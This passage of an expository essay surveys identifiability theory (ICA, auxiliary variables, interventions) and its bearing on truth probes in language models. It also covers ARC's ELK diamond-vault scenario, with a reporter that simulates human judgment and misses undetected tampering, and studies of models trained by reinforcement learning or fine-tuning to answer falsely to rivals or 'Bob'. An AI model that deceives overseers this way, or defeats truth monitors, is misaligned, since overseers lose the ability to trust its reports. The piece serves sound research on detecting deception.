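Truth is a linear direction in both models, as the theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires, and so is the speaker's view. Suppose a method without labels picks the direction of greatest variance. The projection onto this direction is 0.85t + 1.38s in model B, where its sign always matches s, and 1.38t + 0.85s in model C, where its sign always matches t. The method would therefore report the speaker's view in B and the truth in C, although no one could tell the models apart by their output. The CCS loss takes the same values in both, since every probe on B has an exact counterpart on C, but its confidence term favours directions with high variance, which would push training towards different probes.

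ICA does better here because t and s are independent and not Gaussian. It would recover both from either model, though it would not determine which is which or which end of t means "true". In ordinary text, however, speakers are right more often than wrong, so t and s are correlated, and the independent components ICA finds need not include truth.

If truth were nevertheless one of the components, little ambiguity would remain. An activation of 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 components, each with two possible signs, so there would be at most 8,192 (2¹³) candidates. In principle, thirteen yes/no answers could identify the right one, whereas arbitrary rival labellings would require an answer for every question in the dataset. The thirteen answers would have to come from outside the unlabelled objective and concern cases where the candidates disagree.

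## The view that side information can make truth identifiable

Darmois's construction relies on independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real data often carry more information. The samples in a recording are ordered in time, documents come from different sources, and two photographs may show the same object. Researchers in nonlinear ICA use such side information to recover latent factors without labelling any of them. The hope for truth probing is that truth would be one of these factors.

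### What a second segment adds

Go back to the two speakers, whose voices z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The 45-degree mixtures w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 explain the recordings equally well. Now suppose that halfway through, the second speaker starts talking more loudly, so that the variance of z₂ rises from 1 to 4 while that of z₁ stays at 1. In the loud segment,

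covariance of w₁ and w₂ = (variance of z₁ − variance of z₂)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

Each mixture has variance 2.5 there, so their correlation is −0.6 and they cannot be independent. A rotation by any other angle α gives a covariance of size 1.5·|sin 2α|. This is 0 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation swaps the voices or flips their signs.

The loud segment would not be enough by itself, because z₁ and z₂/2 both have variance 1 there, so their 45-degree mixtures are uncorrelated and would pass for independent voices. In the quiet segment, however, the same two mixtures have a covariance of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. One segment gave three equations for four unknown weights, while two segments give six equations for six unknowns, which are the four weights and the two variances in the loud segment.

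When the mixing is linear, the solution can be computed from the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the recordings in the quiet and loud segments. The weights used earlier (0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8) give variances of 0.97 and 0.73 and a covariance of 0.59 in the quiet segment, and 1.45, 2.65 and 1.55 in the loud one. The matrix C₂C₁⁻¹ then has rows (0.4, 1.8) and (−1.2, 4.6). It leaves the vector (0.9, 0.3) unchanged, stretches (0.4, 0.8) by a factor of 4, and changes the direction of every vector that is not a multiple of one of these. The two vectors are the weights with which each voice enters the two microphones, and the factors 1 and 4 are the changes in the voices' variances. If both speakers had become louder by the same amount, the matrix would stretch every vector equally, and the rotation could not be detected, as before.

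Nobody had to label a voice for this. The only extra information was the moment at which the second segment began.

### Auxiliary variables

With curved mixing functions, more segments are necessary. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, gave a general framework for this case. Each observation x comes with an auxiliary variable u, which the researcher also observes. It could be the time segment, the previous observation in a series, a class label, or the text that accompanies an image. The mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. The factors must be independent of each other once u is fixed:

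log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + q_n(z_n, u)

The latent factors need not be independent overall. Guests at a party may all talk more loudly as the evening goes on, which makes their volumes correlated over the whole evening, but their voices can still be independent within any given minute.

Not every extra variable satisfies this condition. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn against computing u from x itself. Suppose u records whether z₁ + z₂ is positive. When the sum is positive, a very low z₁ implies a high z₂, so fixing u makes two independent factors dependent.

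Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a version in which each factor's distribution belongs to an exponential family. Apart from a fixed part and a normalising constant, the density of factor i then has the form

exp[T_i1(z_i)·λ_i1(u) + … + T_ik(z_i)·λ_ik(u)]

The functions T are the statistics of the family, and the numbers λ, which depend on u, determine how much weight each statistic gets. A normal distribution whose mean and variance both change with u has k = 2 statistics, z and z². If the mean is always 0 and only the variance changes, z² is enough and k = 1. The theorem then has three main conditions:

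1. The factors are independent given u, with densities of this form.
2. The mixing function never sends two different sets of factor values to the same observation.
3. There are nk + 1 settings of u, for n factors with k statistics each, that differ enough from each other. Formally, subtracting the λ's of one setting from those of the other nk settings gives a square matrix L, and this matrix must be invertible.

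With 100 factors, nk + 1 is 201 if each factor has two statistics and 101 if only the variances change. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also have a theorem that doesn't assume the exponential form. It requires 2n + 1 settings, which is also 201 for 100 factors.

### Why the mixing function drops out of the proof

The proof has to deal with a mixing function about which the researcher knows almost nothing. Leaving out noise, the density of an observation in setting u is

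log p(x | u) = log p(z | u) + log |J(x)|, with z = f⁻¹(x)

Here J(x) is the Jacobian determinant of f⁻¹, the factor by which f⁻¹ locally stretches or shrinks volumes near x. It may be extremely complicated, but it is the same in every setting. Subtracting the equation for a reference setting u₀ therefore removes it:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σ T_ij(z_i)·[λ_ij(u) − λ_ij(u₀)] + constant

The left-hand side involves only the distributions of x, which the data determine. A rival model that fits the data in every setting, with its own statistics T′, weights L′ and mixing function f′, must give the same left-hand side. Collecting the equations for all nk differences gives

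Lᵀ T(f⁻¹(x)) = L′ᵀ T′(f′⁻¹(x)) + b

where b is a constant vector. Since L is invertible, one can solve for T(f⁻¹(x)), which is a fixed matrix A times T′(f′⁻¹(x)) plus a constant. This also explains the number of settings. Each observation has nk unknown statistics, each difference between settings supplies one equation, and nk differences require nk + 1 settings. The algebra is the same as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues for next-token prediction, with settings in place of tokens and the Jacobian in place of the sum over the vocabulary.

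In the example with the two speakers, subtracting the log-density in the quiet segment from that in the loud one leaves

log p(x | loud) − log p(x | quiet) = 0.375·z₂² − 0.69

This holds for any invertible mixing function, so someone who knows how often each recording occurs in each segment can work out z₂², up to scale and shift, for every recording. With a third segment, in which the first speaker is loud and the second quiet, they can work out z₁² in the same way. The formula nk + 1 also gives three segments for two factors with one statistic each. Three are sufficient but not always necessary, since the linear case above needed only two.

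Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner avoid estimating these densities directly by training a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u's. With unlimited data, the best classifier's score equals log p(x | u) − log p(x), where the Jacobian cancels in the same way. They restrict the score to a sum of terms that each use only one learned feature of x, and prove that under their conditions these features are the factors, up to order and an invertible function of each.

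### Settings that differ enough

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner consider all their assumptions weak or natural except the variation condition. It requires the settings to change the factors in enough different ways, so settings that all differ from one another can still fail it. The table lists some cases for two factors with mean 0, where the theorem needs three settings.

| Variances of (z₁, z₂) in the three settings | What changes | Condition met? |
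|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1) | Each factor separately | Yes |
| (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) | Both, at different rates | Yes |
| (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) | Both, in step | No |
| (1, 1), (1, 4), (1, 9) | Only z₂ | No |

The second row follows an example from Khemakhem and colleagues, in which one variance is u and the other u². They also show that if the λ's vary randomly and independently across settings, the condition holds with probability 1. It can fail when a few common causes drive all the changes. In the third row, the cloud of points gets bigger but stays round, so a rotation can't be detected in any of the three settings. In a larger system, if two Gaussian factors never change, nothing rules out a rotation within that pair.

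### What remains ambiguous

The equation at the end of the proof still allows a linear mixture of the statistics. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, in most cases, the matrix A only reorders the factors. If k is at least 2, smooth statistics and a smooth mixing function are enough. If k = 1, the statistic must increase in some places and decrease in others, as z² does and z does not. The order of the factors and an invertible function of each one remain unknown. This function may be a rescaling, a change of sign, or something like a logarithm. For a yes/no factor such as truth, one could still set a threshold, so the unknown order is the larger problem, as in linear ICA.

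The factors stay mixed, however many settings there are, if they are Gaussian and only their means change between settings. The cloud of points moves but stays round, so one can rotate the factors and their means together without changing the distribution of the data. This would happen in a dataset where the factors are Gaussian and each source only shifts their averages.

The theorem also assumes continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed the result for discrete data too, but they found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. Their simulations suggest that recovery is also possible with discrete data, but a proof would matter for any application to language, because text is discrete.

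### Tests on synthetic data

Khemakhem and colleagues built the auxiliary variable u into a variational autoencoder by making the reference distribution of the codes depend on it. They call the model iVAE, for identifiable VAE. They tested it on synthetic data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points, where each factor had a different mean and variance in each segment. A neural network with random weights mixed the factors. When each factor iVAE recovered was matched to the true factor it correlated with best, the average correlation was above 0.95. A plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed on the same data. Locatello and colleagues had tested the last two, so the result fits the view that those methods needed more information rather than a better penalty.

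Even when side information makes recovery possible in principle, a method can meet its training objective by a shortcut. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this in another simulation, using an earlier method called time-contrastive learning, which trains a network to guess which segment an observation came from and takes its internal features as the factors. They generated data in which one observed variable was enough to guess the segment. The network guessed well without unmixing anything, and it failed to recover the factors.

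### Pairs that share some factors

Sometimes the side information is a second observation instead of a setting, such as another photograph of the same object in different light. Suppose the two observations in a pair have the factors (z₁, z₂) and (z₁, z₂′), so that only z₂ changes. If the factors go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the mixtures (w₁, w₂) go from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1.41), so both mixtures change. A researcher who knows that one factor stays fixed within each pair can therefore rule out the mixtures, but could not do so from the distribution of single observations alone.

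Let h be any feature that takes the same value on both members of every pair. Then h(z₁, z₂) = h(z₁, z₂′) for all values of z₂ and z₂′ that can occur together with z₁, so h cannot depend on z₂. The factors need not be independent, and the mixing function need only be invertible. A constant feature also meets the condition but is useless, much like the probe that always outputs 0.5 under the consistency loss of CCS. Choosing the feature that keeps as much information as possible while staying constant within pairs excludes this solution. That feature determines z₁ and nothing else.

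If several factors stay fixed, this procedure recovers them only as a block. For example, if someone creates the pairs by recolouring and cropping photographs, the block contains the object's shape, size, identity and everything else that these edits don't change. Darmois's construction still applies inside the block, so the individual factors may still be mixed with each other. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, list work by von Kügelgen and others from 2021 among the results that identify factors only up to such a block.

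Different types of pairs can split a block. With three factors, suppose that some pairs share factors 1 and 2 and others share 2 and 3. A feature that is constant within all of these pairs can depend only on factor 2, provided that every combination of factor values can occur. Adding pairs that share 1 and 3 isolates each factor as the overlap of two types, if the researcher knows the type of each pair. The researcher doesn't need to observe the factors' values but must know correctly what the pairs have in common. If truth and topic always stayed fixed together, no amount of such data would separate them.

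### Several views of one source

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* studies two simultaneous views of the same factors, such as two instruments' recordings of one event, where the views have different and unknown mixing functions. The first view is a function of the factors, and the second is a function of a copy in which independent noise disturbs each factor separately. A classifier learns to tell matched views from mismatched ones, as in the method with shuffled auxiliary variables. Under a condition on the noise, it recovers the factors from the first view up to order and an invertible function of each. If both views are noisy, it recovers only the noisy copies, although these approach the factors as the noise shrinks. The paper also gives conditions for recovering the factors exactly in the limit of infinitely many noisy views.

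The noise is essential because without it one could compute the second view from the first, so the second view would not resolve the ambiguity. Noise that disturbs each true factor separately can identify the factors, because a wrong mixture would generally turn it into noise shared between coordinates. The required condition on the noise, called "sufficiently distinct views", is close to the variation condition for auxiliary variables. It fails for some very ordinary noise, such as additive Gaussian noise of fixed variance on two or more factors. For example, with two standard normal factors and equal Gaussian noise on both, rotating the factors and their noisy copies by the same angle leaves the distribution of the two views unchanged.

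### Data filtered by concept

All these methods aim at every factor, or at whichever ones happen to stay fixed. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim only at a chosen few. They define a concept as a direction a in the space of the factors, so that its value in an observation is m = a·z. For the concept "red", m might be the intensity of the colour. Someone collects a base dataset and then filters it, keeping mostly the observations whose value is close to some number b. The person's judgement of the value is noisy, and Rajendran and colleagues assume that this noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Then

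log p(x | filtered) − log p(x | base) = −(m − b)²/(2σ²) + constant

The Jacobian cancels again, and this time the distribution of the factors cancels too. The factors can therefore have any distribution and depend on each other in any way. These assumptions are considerably weaker than those of the auxiliary-variable theorems.

One filtered dataset gives the distance of m from b, but not which side of b it lies on. A second filter determines the side. With filters at b = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the difference between the two equations is (0.55 − m)/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is linear in m and so gives the concept's value up to scale and shift. One concept therefore needs three datasets, counting the base, and n concepts need n + 2. The directions must be linearly independent, and for any two concepts, each must appear without the other in the filter of some dataset. The researcher does not need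 to know which concepts each filter used.

The number of datasets needed does not depend on the total number of factors. Seven datasets are enough to recover five concepts from a system with 1,000 factors, whereas methods that recover every factor generally need about 1,000. Rajendran and colleagues also adapted a proof by Khemakhem and colleagues, but that version needs 2n + 1 datasets for n concepts, or eleven for five. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, three to eight factors, and linear or curved mixing, the correlation between recovered and true concept values averaged between 0.86 and 0.98. These systems were small, and their base distribution was a mixture of Gaussians.

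The filter is the weak point for truth probing. Someone must be able to select observations by the value of the concept, and selecting statements by their truth is very close to labelling them.

### Interventions

Filtering selects among existing observations, whereas an intervention changes a factor directly, for example by fixing it at one value. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, the conference version of the paper by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, points out that interventions are often harder to obtain, and that nobody can set some concepts, such as psychological traits, to a chosen value. Where interventions are possible, they are very informative, because if an experimenter holds one factor constant, the correct representation has a coordinate that also stays constant, and most wrong ones do not. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) reports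 near-perfect recovery on synthetic data with one such intervention per factor. On images, recovery improved as the number of interventions per factor increased.

One intervention can also fix several factors at once, which greatly reduces the number of environments (datasets collected under different conditions) needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study linear mixing of factors that may influence each other. In each environment, an intervention holds an unknown subset of the factors constant, so the data vary only along directions that come from the remaining factors. Lee and colleagues compare these directions across environments to work out which factors each intervention fixed. The weights of a given factor are then the one direction common to all the environments in which it varies. For this to work, any two factors must each be fixed in some environment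 where the other varies.

Nine environments with interventions, plus one without, are enough for 100 factors if each factor is fixed in a different set of four of those nine environments. There are 126 such sets, and none contains another, so the condition holds. With eight environments instead of nine, at most 70 factors can satisfy it.

| Method | What the researcher observes | Datasets for 100 factors or concepts | What remains unknown |
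|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | The setting of each observation | 201 (with two statistics per factor) | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Which filter each observation passed | 102 | Order, and each concept's scale and shift |
| Lee and colleagues | The environment of each observation | 10 | Order, and each factor's scale |

Stronger assumptions reduce the number of datasets needed. Lee and colleagues need only ten because they assume that the mixing is linear and that interventions hold their targets completely constant, which few real interventions do.

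### How much data

The theorems on auxiliary variables, pairs and views describe what one could recover from unlimited data. Finite-sample results are more recent, and the linear case has the best ones. Lee and colleagues show that the average error in the mixing weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(r·log(pn)/n)

where n is the number of observations, p the number of observed variables, and r the largest number of factors that vary in any one environment. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data. They know of only one earlier error bound for this kind of problem, and it falls as n^(−1/4), which means sixteen times as much data for half the error.

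Nonlinear mixing is harder. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gave the first finite-sample bound for the method that trains a classifier on shuffled auxiliary variables. The paper's measure of error is 0 if each learned feature depends on only one factor. The bound on the square of this error falls roughly as N^(−1/4) with the number of samples N, until it reaches a floor that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal classifier. The bound also contains the factor 1/σ*², where σ* measures how far the settings are from violating the variation condition. Halving σ* makes the bound four times as high, and making up for that would take 4⁴ = 256 times as many samples. This upper bound may be very pessimistic, but it suggests that settings which barely satisfy the condition are of little practical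 use.

The bound also predicts a trade-off in network size, because a small network represents the ideal classifier badly and a large one needs more data. Lyu and Fu tested this on two factors in five time segments, with 5,000 and 10,000 samples. Recovery improved as they widened the network's layers from 4 to 64 units, then worsened as they widened them further to 512.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much better result, in which the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to d/(ε²Δ). Here d is the number of factors, ε is the error, and Δ measures how much the factors' distributions differ between the two most similar settings. There are good reasons to doubt this claim. If two Gaussian factors have variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) in three settings, Δ is positive, yet no sample size can rule out a rotation. The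 argument that no method could do better is also unconvincing, because all its test cases share one mixing function, and a method that always returned the inverse of that function would succeed in every case. In Jiang's simulations, the error hardly fell with more data. The theory predicts that it falls as n^(−0.5) with n samples, but in the best configuration the paper highlights, it fell as n^(−0.0014).

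Fokkema and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples it takes to find out which factor is which, assuming that an earlier method has already separated them. They look for the factor that best predicts the labels, with a penalty that favours using a single factor. In the simplest version, where label and factor differ only by scale and noise, the error bound falls as 1/√n with the number of labels n and grows slowly with the number of factors. At a 5% risk of failure, going from 10 factors to 1,000 requires only about 1.8 times as many labels for the same bound.

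The guarantee assumes, however, that no two recovered factors have a correlation above 1/14, or about 0.07, in the labelled data. If truth and the speaker's view were two of the factors, each balanced between yes and no, speakers would have to be right less than 54% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fokkema and colleagues report good results on synthetic data and images even when the earlier method had not fully separated the factors. But the more often speakers are right, the fewer labelled examples there are in which truth and the speaker's view differ.

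## The view that labels do not settle the matter either

Even a probe that fits correct labels perfectly may track what people would say rather than the truth. People can label a statement only if they can find out whether it is true, and on such statements the two kinds of probe give the same answers. Logistic regression with labels did well in all the experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues distracted the unsupervised methods, but this doesn't remove the problem. Simulated speakers cause similar trouble for unlabelled objectives.

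### Reporting the truth and predicting people

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes this argument using the example of an AI system that runs a vault with a diamond inside. A model called the predictor takes the first part of a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter does the same job as a truth probe, but it can be a much more complex network.

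People train the reporter on labeled scenes that are simple enough for them to judge with certainty. At least two reporters fit these labels perfectly. One, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
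|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief takes it in plain sight | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | There | Gone | There |

The training set contains scenes like the first two, on which the reporters have identical loss. Adding scenes like the third would make things worse, because people would label them wrongly and training would then penalise the translator.

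Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. A human operator could secretly tamper with the camera and label the scene with what really happened. A simulator of an ordinary observer would get some of these scenes wrong. A simulator of a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right but would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a predictor may produce some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. If people instead adopted the predictor's own picture of the world, it might contain nothing they could recognise as a diamond, and they would have no way to label one.

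They conclude that training also needs a regulariser or an inductive bias that favours the translator, much as Locatello and colleagues concluded for unlabelled data. A preference for simple reporters is the obvious candidate, but it could favour the wrong reporter. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes a predictor whose model of the world is vastly more detailed than the human one. Translating that model could then take more computation than imitating a person.

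The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. At some point the screen goes up between two frames, and the simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "there" although almost nothing has changed. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. In that case, the translator's answers would jump instead.

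These counterexamples show only that a training strategy could fail. ARC rejects a strategy as soon as it can describe one consistent case of failure, and it acknowledges that such cases may not come up in practice. The argument does establish that good performance on labelled cases is not enough to rule out failure on the others. Experiments are needed to find out how a real network behaves on those remaining cases.

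### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game small enough that the experimenter knows every label. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

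| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trusts the model only on ally trials and fits a probe to those trials. On every one of them, the secret bit t equals the prescribed answer a. Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise a sum of losses, one per trial, and each loss depends only on the activation and the label. Replacing t with a changes no term in the sum, so the "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" have the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two candidate labels agree on all the data used for fitting, so the fit cannot distinguish them.

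On rival trials a = 1 − t, and the two readings make opposite predictions. The measure is again AUROC, here the share of pairs of trials with different labels that the probe ranks in the right order. Take four rival trials with these scores:

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

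If the label is the secret bit, the probe should rank A and B above C and D. It orders only one of the four pairs correctly, B and C, so its AUROC is 1/4. If the label is the prescribed answer, the probe should rank C and D above A and B. It then orders the other three pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 3/4. Changing the label reverses the correct order of every pair, so the two AUROCs add up to 1 for any set of scores (if ties count as half). A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

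Jayabahu obtained this result at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, after reinforcement learning on the game had led the model to answer falsely on every evaluated rival trial. Over three training runs, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 as a truth probe. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. Without the second probe, one might have concluded that training had taught the model to hide or erase the truth. Several studies have reported truth probes that score below chance on deceptive models. Jayabahu claims only that such a score is not enough to show that the information is gone, not that aliasing caused those failures.

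The secret bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "is a rival" can reproduce that pattern, so the second probe must have used other information in the activations and is not simply the first probe reversed.

Aliasing does not determine which reading a probe will follow. In most of the deceptive models, including the Gemma model, the ally probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones. Two other deceptive models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. In those, the probe did not reverse, and it scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer.

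### Two perfect probes that disagree

A second experiment used no reinforcement learning and a simpler version of the game, in which the model answers with the bit itself instead of a letter. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B one of 15 instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and kept it fixed. For each of the other 14 instructions, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on that instruction's own ally trials.

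The new probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, whereas the fixed probe always scored at least 0.875. For one instruction, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. The usual check, testing a probe on held-out data of the same kind, could not have revealed this difference. Fixed probes are not always better, though. When Jayabahu applied them to a version of the game in which the model must work out the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

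The main limit of the study is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be detecting a copy of the input rather than anything the model concluded. In another version, the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 for Gemma and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model that Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in that version, so it has no equivalent of the study's starkest result. All answers were also single tokens. In the first experiment, the successful probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, so the cause of the improvement is not entirely clear.

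### Other properties that agree with truth

The game has two candidate labels, but ordinary statements have many more. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe learns to predict the label and that people can label only statements that are unambiguous and easy to verify. On such data, truth coincides with properties such as "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community".

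Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. They trained small neural networks on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B, using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. Accuracy was between 81% and 83% on scientific facts, which were left out of the training data. It fell to between 37% and 41% when they negated the test statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and labelled negations about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The scores well below 50% would make sense if the probes had learned how closely a sentence resembles a known fact and were largely unaffected by the "not". However, the three layers they used (52, 56 and 60 of 60) are near the model's output, where Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also tended to fail.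 Jayabahu cites a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which found that fitting on both affirmative and negated statements separates a general truth direction from one that depends on negation.

### Does the model have beliefs to find?

Even a probe that is always right may not identify the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his views. A probe is like the forecaster because it is fitted to give correct answers, not to match what the model believes.

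They adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The forecasts fail the second condition because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Probe accuracy tests only the first condition.

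Jayabahu's results show that a direction can meet one of the first two conditions and largely fail the other. Adding the successful probe's direction to the activations of the deceptive Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. At layer 32 of a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the direction with the better truth reading had less effect on the answers than the ally-fitted direction. The experiment gives no support to calling the direction a belief. It also doesn't prove that the model ignores the bit, because it covered only some layers and strengths and pushed every trial the same way.

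Some critics go further and deny that language models have beliefs at all, arguing that they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal does not determine the means it uses. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a language model may similarly predict text better by keeping track of what is true. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject several arguments against the idea that language models represent the world, including the argument that the models rely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

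If beliefs come in degrees, true/false labels are also too coarse. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest fitting probes on statements about chance. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the statement "The ball drawn is purple" can be labeled 0.4. This would supply labels for uncertain cases, but it would not show that the model uses the number the probe finds.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

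The game also guarantees that every bit is 0 or 1, but many statements are not simply true or false. "France is hexagonal", one of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, is true enough for some purposes and false for others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a model may have enough information to support a statement, enough to support its negation, or not enough for either. A probe with only two classes cannot represent the last case.

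Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also invented names to make statements that no model could know about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes with two classes often labelled these statements true or false with confidence, even though the researchers had added an option to abstain when uncertain. Probes with three classes did substantially better, and their directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. The researchers measured how many separate directions the pair amounts to, where a single axis gives 1, and their best probe gave 1.93.

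CCS assumes that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that measured support would give a low score to both halves of a contrast pair about Staakess. With p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.1, the consistency loss is (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64, so fitting would push the probe away from these low scores, even though they are the most sensible answer.

The invented names are a weak stand-in for real ignorance, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad partly concede. A probe could detect that a name looks unfamiliar without detecting anything about truth, and a claim about a nonexistent city is arguably false. The experiment is evidence for a third state of information in the model, which is compatible with every clear statement being true or false in the world.

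Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also give an example of how human labels can differ from what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if the name Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no stored answer for a probe to find.

### Labels from cases where the candidates disagree

The most direct reply is that aliasing depends on the data, and better-chosen data remove it. Jayabahu's second probe, for example, had labelled rival trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer differ. For ordinary statements, the question for each rival property is whether people could label a statement where that property and truth differ.

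| Rival property | Where it differs from truth | Can people label such cases? |
|---|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | True statements with "not" | Yes |
| Commonly believed | Popular misconceptions | Yes |
| What the model will answer | Questions it answers wrongly | Yes, if the answer is known |
| Accepted by the scientific community | Errors that science has yet to discover | No |
| What the best-informed evaluator would conclude | Tampering that no evaluator can detect | No |

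Labels can thus rule out many of the candidate properties, including those behind the failures on negated statements. Christiano and colleagues worry about the properties that remain. Jayabahu acknowledges the more immediate obstacle that people building a monitor for a deceptive model may have no labelled examples of its deception if nobody has caught it yet.

### Models trained to answer falsely for Bob

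Another reply is that a probe fitted on trusted cases may track the truth anyway, and that researchers can test this on models whose false answers they have designed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on each of 12 question sets, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but make a systematic error when the name Bob appears. For example, when Bob appears in an addition problem, the model answers "true" if the proposed result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one.

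Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on prompts with Alice and noted that these could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob. They scored each method on a scale from 0%, the level of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, to 100%, the level of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 89%. When fitted on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Leaving out two subjects on which the models had barely learned Bob's errors, scores ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on film and product reviews and on which hemisphere a city is in.

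The choice of layer mattered, as in Jayabahu's game. Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does at its best layer. Applying this rule takes no labels for Bob's prompts, but they adopted it after seeing that middle layers transferred better.

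CCS also seldom followed Bob's errors. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they used all questions, including Bob's. So examples on which the candidates disagree hurt CCS, which had no labels, although they helped Jayabahu's probe, which had labels for them.

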